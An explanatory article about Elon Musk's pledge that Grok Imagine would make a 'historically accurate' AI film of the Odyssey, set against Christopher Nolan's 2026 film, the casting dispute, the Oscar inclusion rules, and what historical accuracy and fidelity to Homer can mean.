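# Musk's promise of a historically accurate Odyssey: the Grok version and Christopher Nolan's film

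## Homer's poem and Nolan's film

The *Odyssey*, an ancient Greek epic poem traditionally attributed to Homer, tells of a king's long journey home from the Trojan War. Christopher Nolan's film of it, *The Odyssey*, opened in American and British cinemas on 17 July 2026. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had been attacking the film for months on X, the social network he bought in 2022, chiefly over its casting. On 22 July, *Is Elon Musk Making His Own Version Of 'The Odyssey'?* (Italiano, 2026) reported that he had promised a rival, a full-length, "historically accurate" feature film made with AI before the end of the year.

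The job went to SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and was called xAI until SpaceX acquired it. Its tool is Grok Imagine, which makes images and short video clips from written descriptions. On 23 October 2026 the Grok Imagine account on X released a seven-minute video labelled "Episode 1". The announcement did not give the total number of episodes, according to *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

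Any comparison between Episode 1 and Nolan's film is lopsided, because Episode 1 is seven minutes of generated video and the film is a studio production of nearly three hours. Comparing them, and judging whether Episode 1 did what Musk promised, also requires some knowledge of Homer's poem, because a viewer without it cannot tell where either version departs from the poem.

### The poem

The *Odyssey* has 12,109 lines of unrhymed verse, divided into 24 chapter-length parts called books. Most scholars date it to the 8th or 7th century BC. The World History Encyclopedia gives the 8th century and adds that some would put it as late as the 6th. The Greeks adopted their alphabet only in the 8th century, so nobody could have written the poem down in its present form much earlier.

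For centuries before the Odyssey was written down, singers performed stories like it aloud, composing as they went. In the early 20th century, the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord showed that the Homeric poems bear the marks of that practice. Singers used ready-made phrases that fitted the metre, so even someone who could not read could improvise at great length. Repeated epithets and stock introductions to speeches still run through the text. The content probably varied from one performance to the next. Scholars still disagree about how the surviving version came out of this tradition, and about whether there was ever a single poet called Homer. The division into 24 books is also probably a later addition, which many credit to scholars in Alexandria.

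The story takes place after the Trojan War, in which an alliance of Greek kings besieged and sacked Troy. Tradition places the war in the Late Bronze Age, which in Greece lasted from roughly 1600 to 1100 BC. However much of the legend is historical, the poem is set several centuries before it was composed.

Odysseus, king of the island of Ithaca, has been away for twenty years, ten at the siege of Troy and ten on the way home. In his absence, 108 suitors are pressing his wife Penelope to remarry. Their son Telemachus goes looking for news and visits Sparta, where King Menelaus lives again with Helen, whose flight or abduction to Troy started the war. Odysseus is alive on the island of the nymph Calypso, who has kept him for seven years and releases him only when the gods insist. The sea god Poseidon wrecks his raft, and he washes up in the land of the Phaeacians, where he tells the story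 of his wanderings. His story includes most of the famous adventures: the man-eating Cyclops Polyphemus, Poseidon's son, whom Odysseus blinds; Circe, who turns his men into pigs; the Sirens; and the six-headed Scylla. He also describes meeting the dead, among them Agamemnon, who led the Greeks at Troy and whose wife Clytemnestra helped murder him when he came home. The Phaeacians then take Odysseus to Ithaca. The goddess Athena disguises him as a beggar, he wins an archery contest for Penelope's hand, and he kills the suitors with Telemachus's help. Penelope accepts him only after he shows that he knows how their bed was built.

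The poem tells its story out of order, and any adaptation has to decide how to handle that. It begins near the end of the story, and Odysseus does not appear in person until the fifth book. The monsters come mainly in books 9 to 12, where Odysseus himself describes them, so a reader may wonder how much he is making up. Helen has only a few scenes, and Clytemnestra has none, though other characters talk about her.

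### How Nolan made the film

Nolan adapted the *Odyssey* straight after *Oppenheimer*, his 2023 film about the atomic bomb, which won the Academy Awards for best picture and best director. He began the script in March 2024, working from several English translations, and has said he was drawn to the project partly because Hollywood had never made a large *Odyssey* film. Universal Pictures released the film, which runs for 173 minutes and is rated R in the United States. Its reported production budget was $250 million.

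Matt Damon plays Odysseus, Anne Hathaway plays Penelope and Tom Holland plays Telemachus. Robert Pattinson plays Antinous, the most dangerous of the suitors. Zendaya plays Athena, Charlize Theron plays Calypso and Samantha Morton plays Circe. Lupita Nyong'o, who is Kenyan-Mexican, plays both Helen and Clytemnestra, who are sisters in Greek myth. Musk objected most to her casting, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Elliot Page, who was rumoured early on to be playing the warrior Achilles, plays Sinon, a soldier whom the Greeks sacrifice as a decoy so that the Trojans will bring in the wooden horse. Sinon does not appear in the *Odyssey*, and Nolan borrowed the character from other ancient sources, mainly Virgil's *Aeneid*, a Latin epic of the 1st century BC. The whole cast, including the British actors, speaks modern English with American accents, at Nolan's insistence.

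Filming took 91 days between February and August 2025. The fortified village of Aït Benhaddou in Morocco served as Troy. The crew shot Cyclops scenes around a cave near Pylos in southern Greece, exteriors of Ithaca on the Sicilian island of Favignana, and the land of the dead on Iceland's black beaches. They also filmed in Scotland and Malta and on Universal's lot in Los Angeles. Greece's state film body contributed more than €6.5 million. Sahrawi representatives and festival organisers protested against a few days of shooting in Western Sahara, most of which Morocco has occupied since the 1970s. The production sailed the *Draken Harald Hårfagre*, a large modern Viking-style longship, as Odysseus's ship.

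The film's main technical claim is that it is the first theatrical release shot entirely with IMAX 70mm film cameras, according to IMAX (2026), the large-format cinema company. 70mm film has a much bigger frame than standard 35mm, so it holds far more detail. The cameras are bulky and noisy, so earlier directors, including Nolan, used them only for selected scenes. IMAX developed a new camera for the production, along with equipment that let the crew record dialogue during the take. Even so, one load of film lasts about three minutes, and in longer scenes the actors had to stop and wait for a reload. The crew used more than two million feet of film, and the stock alone cost about $3 million. Only 41 cinemas in the world could show the film in the full 70mm format, according to *‘He’s an analog man in a digital AI world’* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

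Nolan is also known for practical effects, which are created physically in front of the camera. The Cyclops combines a full-size mechanical puppet with a performance by the actor Bill Irwin. Seven-foot stuntmen played the Laestrygonians, giants who destroy most of the fleet, and fought body doubles about five feet tall. The film also uses computer imagery, and the effects company DNEG worked on about 400 shots. Scylla is mostly digital, and DNEG's artists retouched all of the Cyclops footage, in places using a fully digital version of the creature.

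### What Nolan changed

The film keeps the poem's outline but changes much within it. The main plot leaves out the Phaeacians. Odysseus leaves Calypso by raft and comes ashore in Ithaca, so he has no court to tell about his adventures. Instead, he recalls them while he is still on Calypso's island, where her lotus flowers have taken away his memory. In Homer, the lotus belongs to a separate episode, and his crewmen eat it. Nolan mostly keeps the gods out of sight and uses storms and other natural events to represent them, reasoning that the characters' fear would affect an audience more than actors throwing thunderbolts. Athena is the exception, though she takes the form of a young priestess who died in the sack of Troy.

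The largest change centres on that death. Nolan's Odysseus is a guilty man who confesses to Penelope that at Troy he broke the sacred law between guests and hosts, killed the priestess and desecrated Athena's statue. The script ties this to the real fall of many eastern Mediterranean palace states around 1200 BC. Egyptian records of the period describe attacks by raiders whom historians call the Sea Peoples. In the film, Ithacans live in fear of these raiders, who turn out to have been the Greeks themselves. At the end, Odysseus gives his throne to Telemachus and sails into exile with Penelope. Homer's Odysseus takes his kingdom back, although a prophet has told him that he must make one more journey.

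### Reviews and ticket sales

Most critics admired the film. Rotten Tomatoes, which counts favourable and unfavourable reviews, lists 94% of 517 reviews as positive. Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, gives it 88 out of 100. Audiences polled by CinemaScore gave it an A. The American Film Institute and the National Board of Review both named it among their ten best films of 2026. Some critics at prominent publications disliked it, including Stephanie Zacharek, who called it an "eye-glazing dud" in *Time*. Several reviewers complained about the sound mixing and the dialogue.

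Classicists were more critical. Emily Wilson, whose 2017 translation Nolan had named as an inspiration, wrote in the *London Review of Books* that the film lacked psychological and ethical depth, and thought that turning Odysseus into a remorseful soldier had taken away his resourcefulness. Mary Beard felt the film lacked the poem's humour and sex. Victor Davis Hanson, a conservative who shares few of Wilson's views on Homer, also felt that Nolan had diminished the hero, and blamed the gloom and self-absorption of the present age. Some people who know the poem well, with differing politics, thus thought Nolan had been unfaithful to Homer. They objected mostly to the character of Odysseus and the tone of the story, whereas Musk objected mostly to the cast.

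The film took $264 million worldwide in its opening weekend, Nolan's best start. IMAX said its screens accounted for $52 million of that, about a fifth. Osmonbekov says the film made back its budget in three days, which is too generous, because cinemas keep a large part of ticket sales and the $250 million budget does not include marketing.

Any doubt that the film would make a profit ended quickly. By 10 August it had grossed $1.104 billion, the most of any Nolan film, ahead of *The Dark Knight Rises* (Cremona 2026, *The Odyssey makes history for director Christopher Nolan*). Ten days later it had passed $1.35 billion and taken the all-time record for an R-rated film (Fuster 2026, *'The Odyssey' Passes 'Deadpool & Wolverine' for All-Time R-Rated Box Office Record*). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported a total of $1.79 billion on 27 October, four days after Episode 1 came out. The total has since risen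 to about $1.81 billion, roughly a third of it from the United States and Canada. Universal is returning the film to more than 1,000 North American screens on 11 December.

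## What Musk promised and how he came to promise it

As late as 2024, Musk was calling Nolan "awesome" and praising *Oppenheimer*, according to *Elon Musk's descent into racist absurdity*, from Oligarch Watch, a newsletter fiercely critical of Musk. He turned on the director in January 2026, when reports circulated that Lupita Nyong'o would play Helen. An X user complained that Helen was fair-skinned and blonde and that the casting was an insult to Homer. Musk replied, "Chris Nolan has lost his integrity," in a post that IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Attacks Christopher Nolan for Casting Lupita Nyong'o* (2026) dates to 31 January. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Questions Lupita Nyong'o's Beauty in Reignited Crusade Against 'The Odyssey'* (2026) makes clear that the word "insult" was the user's, not Musk's. In much of the record, somebody else makes the accusation and Musk endorses it in a few words.

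### The attacks on the casting

The main campaign began in May. On 12 May *Time* published a profile of Nolan that confirmed Nyong'o's two roles. Matt Walsh, a conservative commentator, wrote that nobody really thinks she is the most beautiful woman in the world, and that Nolan was a coward who feared being called racist if he gave the part to a white woman. Musk answered "True". When another user asked why directors were so keen to "race swap white characters", he replied, "He wants the awards," as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Two hostile newsletters counted his posts. Oligarch Watch found 45 against Nyong'o's casting in the days after 10 May, and Spitfire News (2026) found more than 60 about the film in a single week. Musk also shared a fake "first look" at Nyong'o as Helen, made by altering a still from *12 Years a Slave*, in which she plays an enslaved woman.

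Musk's other main target was Elliot Page, who is transgender. Musk called a meme mocking Page a "banger", and said the idea of Page playing Achilles was "one of the dumbest and twisted things I've ever heard". Universal had not confirmed any role for Page at the time. The Daily Beast's *Triggered Musk Vows to Remake ‘The Odyssey’ in Worst Way Possible* later presented the remark as being about Page's actual role, Sinon, but Musk had been objecting to Page as Achilles, a role Page did not play.

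Along with the insults, Musk offered an argument. He regards the *Odyssey* as a foundational work of European literature and Helen as a white woman, and he wrote that casting a Black actress as Helen was no more right than casting a white man as Shaka Zulu, the 19th-century Zulu king. By his reasoning, people who would object to a white Shaka should also object to Nolan's Helen. Musk also complained that the cast included no Greeks. To Vima (2026), a Greek newspaper, reported that he was accusing Hollywood of sidelining Greek heritage in favour of identity politics.

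Oligarch Watch replied that Shaka was a real person, whereas Helen is a mythical daughter of Zeus. Nyong'o made a similar point about the story as a whole. This objection works against Musk's comparison, but it wouldn't if he had chosen a figure from African legend. The complaint about Greek actors is weaker. Matt Damon and Anne Hathaway are not Greek, but Spitfire News observed that Musk singled out only Black, Latino and transgender members of the cast. In May he also called *Troy* (2004) "an epic movie", though its leading actors, including Brad Pitt as Achilles, were not Greek. It's hard to believe that the absence of Greeks was his main concern.

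### The charge about the Oscars

By the middle of May Musk was making a more specific accusation, that Nolan had "desecrated the Odyssey so that he would be eligible for an Academy ...". He demanded to know who had added "DEI lies" (DEI is short for diversity, equity and inclusion) to the eligibility rules, and said the award should just be about making the best movie. IBTimes UK's *'DEI Lies'* quotes both posts. In another post he called Nolan "an anti-White racist". Ritman (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Grok Will Make an AI ‘Odyssey’ Film*, dates that post to March, probably wrongly, since he pairs it with the remark about wanting awards, which Musk made on 12 May.

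Unlike a complaint about taste, this charge is one that anybody can check. The rules are the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Representation and Inclusion Standards*, which the Academy introduced in 2020 and has applied in full since the 2024 awards. They affect Best Picture and no other category. To be eligible, a film has to meet any two of these four standards:

- On screen, it needs a lead or significant supporting actor from an underrepresented racial or ethnic group, or a wider cast that is at least 30% people from two or more underrepresented groups (women count as one), or a story centred on such a group.
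- Behind the camera, it needs enough people from underrepresented groups among the heads of department, in other crew jobs or across the crew as a whole.
- The company distributing or financing it offers paid apprenticeships, or training and work opportunities, to people from those groups.
- The company has several senior executives or consultants from those groups working on development, marketing, publicity or distribution.

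The last two standards concern the company, not the cast. A studio that meets them does so for every film it releases, so a Universal film could qualify with any actors. The Daily Wire, the conservative outlet where Walsh works, supported the charge by wrongly presenting the on-screen standard as the whole test. If it were, Nolan would have needed a cast like the one he chose.

Several outlets cite a check by *Variety*, which found that all 98 Best Picture winners would meet the standards, and RedShark News' *Elon Musk claims Grok will make a ‘historically accurate’ Odyssey* calls them a low bar. Nobody was running apprenticeships of this kind when the silent film *Wings* won in 1929, so the finding presumably means that it would pass if a present-day studio released it. *Oppenheimer* is better evidence, because it had a mostly white cast and won in the first year of full enforcement. The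 standards may have kept some films out, since 116 films that qualified for other Oscars were ineligible for Best Picture in the second year. But many had probably never applied, and no serious contender seems to have lost its place, according to TheWrap's *More Than a Third of Oscar-Qualifying Films This Year Are Not Eligible*.

Musk's charge fails as he made it, because Nolan did not need to cast Nyong'o or Page for the film to be eligible. Someone could still claim, more vaguely, that Nolan thought a diverse cast would please the voters. We can't tell from the rules whether that is true, and Musk offered no evidence for it.

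### Two trailers in June

On 4 June Musk moved from criticising Nolan's version to showing an alternative. He posted a 40-second trailer for the *Iliad*, Homer's other epic, set during the Trojan War, and said Grok Imagine 1.5 had made it. The trailer had burning cities, warships, battlefield speeches and an all-white cast, and it drew more than 18.4 million views, according to Greek Reporter's *Elon Musk Fuels Odyssey Casting Debate With AI Trailer* (2026). The creative studio Heavy Pulp was behind the trailer. When Heavy Pulp wrote that it had enjoyed the work, Musk asked whether it wanted to make a full-length film, and the studio said yes.

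The same month, he wrote "Full movies by the end of the year" above a post from his AI company showing a trailer for the *Odyssey*. A creator named David Thompson had made the trailer with the same model, in the style of a 1970s Hollywood epic. It had 36 shots and ran for a little over two minutes. Teslarati, a site enthusiastic about Musk's companies, called it mind-blowing in *Elon Musk predicts Grok will start to challenge Hollywood* (2026) and praised the consistency of its shots. But the article listed staying coherent for the length of a film among the remaining problems.

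Thompson's shots last three or four seconds on average. At that pace, a 90-minute film would need about 1,500 shots, with the same faces, clothes and ships throughout. Musk was fairly cautious about quality in his own forecast. According to Teslarati, he expected AI films to be "watchable" by the end of 2026 and "really good" by the end of 2027.

### The night of 21 July

Nolan's film had been out for less than a week, and had taken in more than $300 million, when an X user suggested that Musk give Mel Gibson $100 million to direct another version. Musk replied, "I'm down." Gibson had made *The Passion of the Christ* with dialogue in Aramaic and Latin. The Daily Beast's *Marvel Director Slams Musk’s ‘Worthless’ Take on ‘The Odyssey’* (2026) quotes a proposal, made just before the pledge, for a film taken straight from the poem and performed in Homeric Greek.

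Ten minutes later he announced another plan. "Before this year ends," he wrote, "Grok Imagine will make a full-length movie of The Odyssey" that would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer". Raw Story's *'Low odds'* (2026) puts the post at about 10:40 p.m. on Tuesday 21 July. That was US Eastern time, so it was already 22 July in Europe, the date many reports give.

Novak (2026), in *@Grok, Can All the Money in the World Buy Good Taste?*, took the ten minutes as a sign of laziness because Musk could have paid for a real film but picked the cheap option. The June posts make that less convincing. Musk had raised the idea of a full-length film with Heavy Pulp nearly seven weeks earlier, and had already given the end of the year as the date for full movies. The talk of Gibson may have prompted the pledge, but Musk already had the idea of making a full-length film.

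Musk shared the pledge with a three-minute clip that Heavy Pulp also posted, according to Digital Camera World's *Elon Musk claims Grok AI will make "historically accurate" Odyssey film* (2026). Salon described the clip as a conversation between Odysseus and Calypso. The Sirens and the god Hermes also appear.

Reporters quickly found mistakes. Novak noticed that the rowers behind Odysseus are not holding their oars and that the oars do not touch the water. In another shot, water runs over Odysseus's back against the direction of the sea. These physical errors would look wrong in a film set in any period. Digital Camera World also listed things from the wrong period: a medieval-looking sword with a long guard and a round pommel, helmets like those of Roman legionaries, and Sirens in yellow dresses that could have come from a modern clothes shop.

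The mistake that got the most attention was what looks like an orange foam earplug in Odysseus's ear. A foam earplug would be about 3,000 years too early, and even a lump of wax would be wrong, because in Homer only the crew plug their ears with beeswax. Odysseus has himself tied to the mast so that he can listen to the Sirens.

Musk did not say that the clip was part of the promised film, and Digital Camera World took it as a demonstration of what Grok could do, so it would be unfair to fault the film for it. But Musk chose the clip to accompany the words "historically accurate". Either he had not looked at it closely, or he was not thinking of swords and helmets. Ritman guessed that "accurate" referred to race, since everyone in the clip is white.

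### What would count as keeping the promise

The pledge has five parts that people can test, and Musk defined only the first with any precision.

The film has to exist by the end of 31 December 2026. Musk wrote "make" and not "release", but outsiders can't check an unreleased film, so the sensible test is whether the public can watch it by then. Ritman joked that the date would suit the awards season. A Grok film would have poor chances at the Oscars, though, because the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) restrict the acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans" and the writing awards to screenplays by human authors.

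Musk gave no running time for his "full-length movie". The most lenient reasonable standard is the Academy's, which treats anything over 40 minutes as a feature. Most people who read the pledge would have expected at least 90 minutes, which seems a fairer standard. He also promised one movie and did not mention episodes. A series that added up to feature length might still count, but only if it was complete by the deadline and took the story as far as Odysseus's return and the killing of the suitors.

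"Grok Imagine will make" is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that the software produces the film with little human help, and Teslarati wondered whether 2026 might be the year when AI "independently authors cinema". But the trailers that Musk held up as examples came from people who used Grok Imagine as a tool. The film should not have to meet a stricter standard than the examples, so human writers, directors and editors should be allowed. Musk did not say how much of the work other companies' software could do. The film would meet his claim if Grok Imagine generated all or nearly all of the moving pictures, but the claim would be misleading if it supplied only some of them.

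Historical accuracy is the hardest part of the promise to define. "There is a cyclops," one literature teacher pointed out on X, and the objection is serious because no version of this story could be accurate in the way a film about a documented event can be. The phrase can still apply to the setting. At a minimum, people in the film should not wear or carry things that did not exist until long afterwards, and the July clip would fail that test. A stricter standard would require ships, armour, houses and clothes from one chosen period. Musk did not name a period or anyone who would check. His months of posts suggest that he also meant white actors in the main roles, but he left that out of the pledge, and a film could satisfy him on casting while getting every object wrong.

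Being "true to the art of Homer" is a separate requirement from historical accuracy, since a film can follow the poem closely and still have the wrong swords. The easier test is whether the characters do what they do in Homer, for the same reasons, with the gods present. "Art" suggests something more, such as the way the poem tells its story, or even its language, if Musk still had a film in Homeric Greek in mind. He did not explain, and his taste in earlier films is not much of a guide, because *Troy*, which he praised, removes the gods altogether.

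As an X user quoted by Raw Story pointed out, Musk "did not say it was going to be good", so a dull or ugly film could pass all five tests.

### Grok's own estimate

The next morning an X user asked Grok about the film's chances, and it gave "low odds" for a full-length, historically accurate film by 31 December. Grok said Grok Imagine's short scenes and dialogue clips were already impressive, but called scaling up to a coherent film of 90 minutes or more, with perfect continuity, a story that flows and fidelity to Homer, "a steep technical climb". It predicted a Rotten Tomatoes score of around 80 to 88 if the film did come out, with striking visuals and faithfulness to the source winning over audiences.

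Raw Story gave Grok too much credit by presenting this as a fact-check of its owner. Nothing in the reply points to inside knowledge of SpaceXAI's plans, staff or budget, and a precise forecast of the reviews for a film that did not yet exist can only be a guess. The reasons for doubt are still good, and they match the problem with long films that Teslarati had raised in June. Novak had a simpler reason for doubt, Musk's record with deadlines. In October 2025 Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he would demonstrate a flying car by the end of that year, but there was still no sign of it in July 2026.

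## What historical accuracy can mean for a film of Homer

Musk promised a "historically accurate" *Odyssey* without saying which history he meant. Den of Geek's *Elon Musk’s AI Odyssey Redo Should Kill AI Movie Talk* pointed out that tradition puts the Trojan War in the 13th or 12th century BC, but nobody wrote the poem down until the 8th or 7th. A filmmaker could try to match the archaeology of the Late Bronze Age, the world of Homer's first listeners, or the poem itself. Musk's complaint about Nolan was mostly about a fourth standard, whether the actors look the way the Greeks imagined the characters.

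A film that meets one of these standards will often break another. In the archery contest near the end of the poem, Penelope's suitors have to string Odysseus's bow and shoot an arrow through a row of twelve axes. Homer makes the axes iron (*Odyssey* 21.3). Iron was a rare luxury in the Late Bronze Age, so a director who wants axes typical of the period has to depart from the poem and make them bronze.

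### The Late Bronze Age

Enough survives from Mycenaean Greece, the palace culture of the Late Bronze Age, for a costume designer to work from. In 1960 excavators at Dendra, near Mycenae, found a complete suit of armour from the 15th century BC, made of overlapping bronze plates with a collar high enough to hide part of the face. Soldiers also wore leather helmets covered in rows of boar's tusk. Homer describes one in the *Iliad* (10.261–265), where a comrade lends Odysseus a helmet with leather cords inside, felt in the middle and white tusks packed closely around the outside. Tales of Times Forgotten's *An Ancient Historian’s Breakdown of Christopher Nolan’s ‘The Odyssey’* (2026), a review on an ancient history blog, calls this the only undisputed description of a real Bronze Age object in either epic.

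Heinrich Schliemann, who dug at Mycenae in the 1870s, thought he had found an object that Homer describes. It was a gold cup with birds on its handles, which, according to Dunn's *I'm an expert on ancient Greece*, reminded him of King Nestor's cup in the *Iliad*. But Nestor's cup has four handles (11.632–635) and Schliemann's has two, and Schliemann's was buried about three centuries before the supposed date of the Trojan War.

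Even the boar's-tusk helmet is awkward in a film. Homer treats it as an heirloom with several previous owners (*Iliad* 10.266–270), while his other heroes generally wear bronze helmets with horsehair crests. An archaeologist would want tusk helmets on many of the soldiers, but a reader of Homer would expect only one, and would not expect it in the *Odyssey*. Equipment also changed within the period. A large bowl from Mycenae, painted in about 1200 BC, shows soldiers with horned and plumed helmets who look nothing like a man in the Dendra armour. A designer therefore has to pick a century, because "Late Bronze Age" is still too vague.

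The main room of a Mycenaean palace was the megaron, a hall with a big round hearth in the middle, columns around it and a throne against one wall. At Pylos its floor was painted plaster. Odysseus's home is humbler. Telemachus digs a trench for the axes and stamps the earth down around them (*Odyssey* 21.120–122), and there is a dung heap outside the gates (17.297). Archaeologists have not identified a Mycenaean palace on Ithaca, so a film has no real building to copy.

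Palace clerks kept accounts on clay tablets in a script called Linear B. Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952 and showed that the Mycenaeans spoke an early form of Greek. Bad Ancient's *Are the Homeric epics an accurate source for the Bronze Age Aegean?* explains that the tablets also confirmed that Mycenaean society was very different from the one in Homer. The tablets are mostly lists of livestock, goods, workers and offerings. No Mycenaean conversation or story survives, so a screenwriter who wanted authentic dialogue would have to invent most of it.

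Ships are even harder to get right, because no Mycenaean warship has survived. Vase paintings, seals and models show long vessels with oars, a single mast and a square sail. Builders in the eastern Mediterranean fastened planks edge to edge with wooden joints and pegs, and Odysseus does something similar when he makes his raft (*Odyssey* 5.247–248).

### Homer's own time

When Odysseus and his men push a burning stake into the Cyclops's eye, Homer compares the hiss to the sound of a smith plunging a hot axe into cold water, which gives iron its strength (*Odyssey* 9.391–393). Quenching hardens iron that contains enough carbon but does not harden bronze. The poet expected listeners to recognise the sound, so they must have lived among ironworkers. Tales of Times Forgotten goes too far in saying that everyday tools in Homer are invariably iron, since Calypso gives Odysseus a bronze axe (5.234–235).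 But the mixture of metals belongs to an age when iron was common and bronze still had prestige.

The society in the poems also looks later than that of the palaces. Local chiefs run small kingdoms without clerks or archives. Writing appears once, in the *Iliad* (6.168–170), where a king scratches "baleful signs" on a tablet. Neither epic mentions the Hittites, whose empire dominated Bronze Age Anatolia. Homer's heroes burn their dead, whereas Mycenaeans usually buried theirs.

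The poet of the *Odyssey*, though, was trying to describe a distant past and partly guessing, so the poem shouldn't be treated as a picture of Greece in about 700 BC. Tales of Times Forgotten calls this "false archaism", a term borrowed from the Homer scholar Peter Gainsford, and gives the example of chariots. The poet of the *Iliad* knew that people had once taken chariots into battle but apparently not how, so his heroes use them as transport and get off to fight. Other details are there to impress, such as a suit of solid gold armour, which would be soft and far too heavy. The classicist Jackie Murray makes the general point in the title of a University at Buffalo piece, *Nolan’s Odyssey is not historically accurate, but neither was Homer’s*.

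Some scholars see more of the Bronze Age in the poem. *Song for the Ages*, from the University of Central Florida, reads the attack on the coastal town of Ismarus, where Odysseus's crew carry off goods and women, as reflecting the upheavals around 1200 BC. That may be right, but Greeks of Homer's time knew about pirates too, so we can't tell from the raid which period the poet had in mind.

Ancient artists did not worry much about any of this, and usually gave the heroes the armour and clothes of their own day. A storage jar from Mykonos, made between about 700 and 650 BC, has one of the earliest pictures of the Trojan Horse, a spindly animal with a tiny head, a huge eye and wheels on its feet. The jar would be a reasonable model for a director who wanted to show the story as its first audiences pictured it.

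These two historical standards mostly don't apply to gods and monsters. A film can still get religion wrong, because excavation can show whom people worshipped. The Linear B tablets, for example, record offerings to Zeus, Poseidon and a goddess called Potnia, "the Mistress", but not to Aphrodite, who is important in Homer. A monster such as the Cyclops can be judged only against the poem or ancient pictures.

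### Fidelity to Homer

Several scholars doubt that fidelity means much for a poem with this history. The University of Melbourne's *Three thousand years old and Homer's Odyssey is still travelling* says there is "no original Odyssey" against which to measure Nolan's. The classicist Emily Hauser says in Crow's (2026) Den of Geek article, *The Odyssey*, that anyone who treats Homer's version as fixed and final has not understood the centuries of performance behind it.

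They are right about how the poem came into being. But when people say "the *Odyssey*", they mean the text that survived, and anyone can look up whether Odysseus tells the Cyclops that his name is "Nobody" (9.366). The flexibility of the tradition is a good reason to forgive a filmmaker for changing the story, but we can still tell when he has changed it.

The poem leaves a lot open, too. Homer never says what the Sirens look like. Their bird bodies come from Greek art, although even Tales of Times Forgotten lists them as part of the poem. A film also has to cut some of it, because a full recitation takes 16 to 18 hours. It's more useful to ask what a director kept, whether the characters still act for the same reasons, and whether anything remains of the way Homer tells the story.

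### What the characters looked like

People who picture Helen as fair-skinned have evidence for it. Homer calls her *leukolenos*, "white-armed", in both the *Iliad* (3.121) and the *Odyssey* (22.227). Home of Homer's *Was Helena Black* (2026) adds that Greek vase painters gave her light skin, as they did other noblewomen. Homer describes Helen's hair only as beautiful, but Sappho, writing around 600 BC, calls her *xanthe*, a word for hair somewhere between blond and reddish-brown. Homer regularly uses the same word for her husband Menelaus (*Odyssey* 4.30, for example).

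The usual reply is that "white-armed" is a stock phrase that fits the metre, and that Homer uses it most often of the goddess Hera. Thia Politeia's *Nolan, Homer, and the Aesthetic of Whiteness* (2026), a blog post against the casting, makes the good point that a stock phrase for admired women still shows what the Greeks admired. Greek women even whitened their faces with poisonous lead powder.

The phrase still reveals little about Helen in particular. PDBY's *We Need to Leave Helen of Troy Sparta Alone*, from a South African student newspaper, argues that it marked women of high status, who did not have to work in the sun. Status can't be the whole explanation, because Homer also uses the phrase for Nausicaa's maids (*Odyssey* 6.239) and Penelope's slaves (19.60). These women share their sex with Helen and Hera, and all but Hera spend much of their time indoors.

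The same caution applies to the vases. Painters working in the black-figure style, the main one in 6th-century Athens, used white for women's skin and black for men's to tell the sexes apart. (Thia Politeia extends the rule to the later red-figure style, but there both sexes are normally the colour of the clay.) The white paint no more proves that Helen was white in the modern sense than the black paint proves that Menelaus was Black.

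Homer's descriptions of men are less consistent. When Athena disguises Odysseus as a beggar, the hair she removes from his head is *xanthos*, "fair" (*Odyssey* 13.399). When she ends the disguise, he becomes *melanchroies*, "dark-skinned", again, and his beard turns dark (16.175–176). Perhaps Homer pictured a sunburnt man with a beard darker than his hair, or perhaps he forgot the earlier description. Tales of Times Forgotten suggests that the words would suit someone with olive skin and black curls, and that they are also compatible with a Black Odysseus.

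A stronger case is Eurybates, Odysseus's herald, who is round-shouldered, dark-skinned and woolly-haired (19.246–247). In the *Iliad* he comes from Ithaca (2.184), so the poems place a dark-skinned man among the Greeks at Troy. But the disguised Odysseus mentions Eurybates's looks to convince Penelope that he really met her husband, and they would hardly work as proof unless they were unusual.

Ms.'s *Christopher Nolan's 'The Odyssey' Reclaims the Diversity of the Ancient World* (2026) cites the Ethiopians, whom the gods like to visit (*Odyssey* 1.22–25), as a precedent for casting Nyong'o. That passage shows respect for a faraway African people but is not about Helen. A better text is 11.522, where Odysseus ranks Memnon as the handsomest man he saw at Troy. Greek tradition made Memnon king of the Ethiopians, but Greek painters tended to give him Greek features and put African attendants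 next to him.

The Greeks almost certainly imagined Helen with light skin. The words used to describe her do not place her in a modern racial group, because the Greeks did not divide people that way. In the 6th century BC, the philosopher Xenophanes contrasted Ethiopians, who made their gods black, with Thracians, who gave theirs blue eyes and red hair. He did not class the Greeks with either group.

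No Bronze Age document names Helen. In myth she is a daughter of Zeus who, in one version, hatched from an egg, and the Spartans worshipped her at a shrine. Even Home of Homer, which argues that she was not Black, accepts that she is a mythological figure and not necessarily a historical one. *The Odyssey of Helen's skin colour* (Andrade, 2026) describes Musk's complaint as an accusation of historical inaccuracy, but the complaint is about fidelity to Homer and later Greek tradition. It has some merit on those terms, but the same standard must then apply to the other characters.

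### Nolan's armour and ships

Nolan says that he did research for his film, but he does not say that it is historically accurate. In *"The Odyssey" Production Information*, Universal's press notes, he recalls finding that little is known about the Bronze Age, so his team filled the gaps with "informed speculation". His costume designer, Ellen Mirojnick, began with Mycenaean frescoes, graves and armour. She also told Soo Hoo (2026), in *How 'The Odyssey' Costumes Weave a Timeless Vision of Greek Mythology*, that the team was "authoring our own mythology". These two approaches are hard to reconcile, since a claim about Mycenaean armour needs evidence that an invented mythology doesn't.

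The argument started with Agamemnon, whose black suit reminded many people of Batman. In TheWrap's *Christopher Nolan Defends ‘The Odyssey’ Armor From History Critics*, Nolan replies that some Mycenaean daggers are made of blackened bronze, which smiths could probably produce by adding gold and silver and treating the metal with sulphur, and that such an expensive material would suit the most powerful of the kings. The daggers are real, but they are small luxury objects and therefore weak evidence for a full suit of blackened armour. They also don't explain the shape of the helmet, which Karwansaray Publishers' *Homer, Helmets, and Hollywood* calls "unhistorical, even fantastical".

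Nicole Budrovich, who works on antiquities at the Getty Villa, a museum in Los Angeles, agreed that the armour was inaccurate but liked it anyway. She said that Agamemnon comes through the gates of Troy like the god of war, his face never clearly visible, and that he needs to be frightening in the film (Migdol and Suaya, 2026, *What Scholars of Antiquity and Ancient Myth Really Thought of The Odyssey*). This seems a fair defence of the design.

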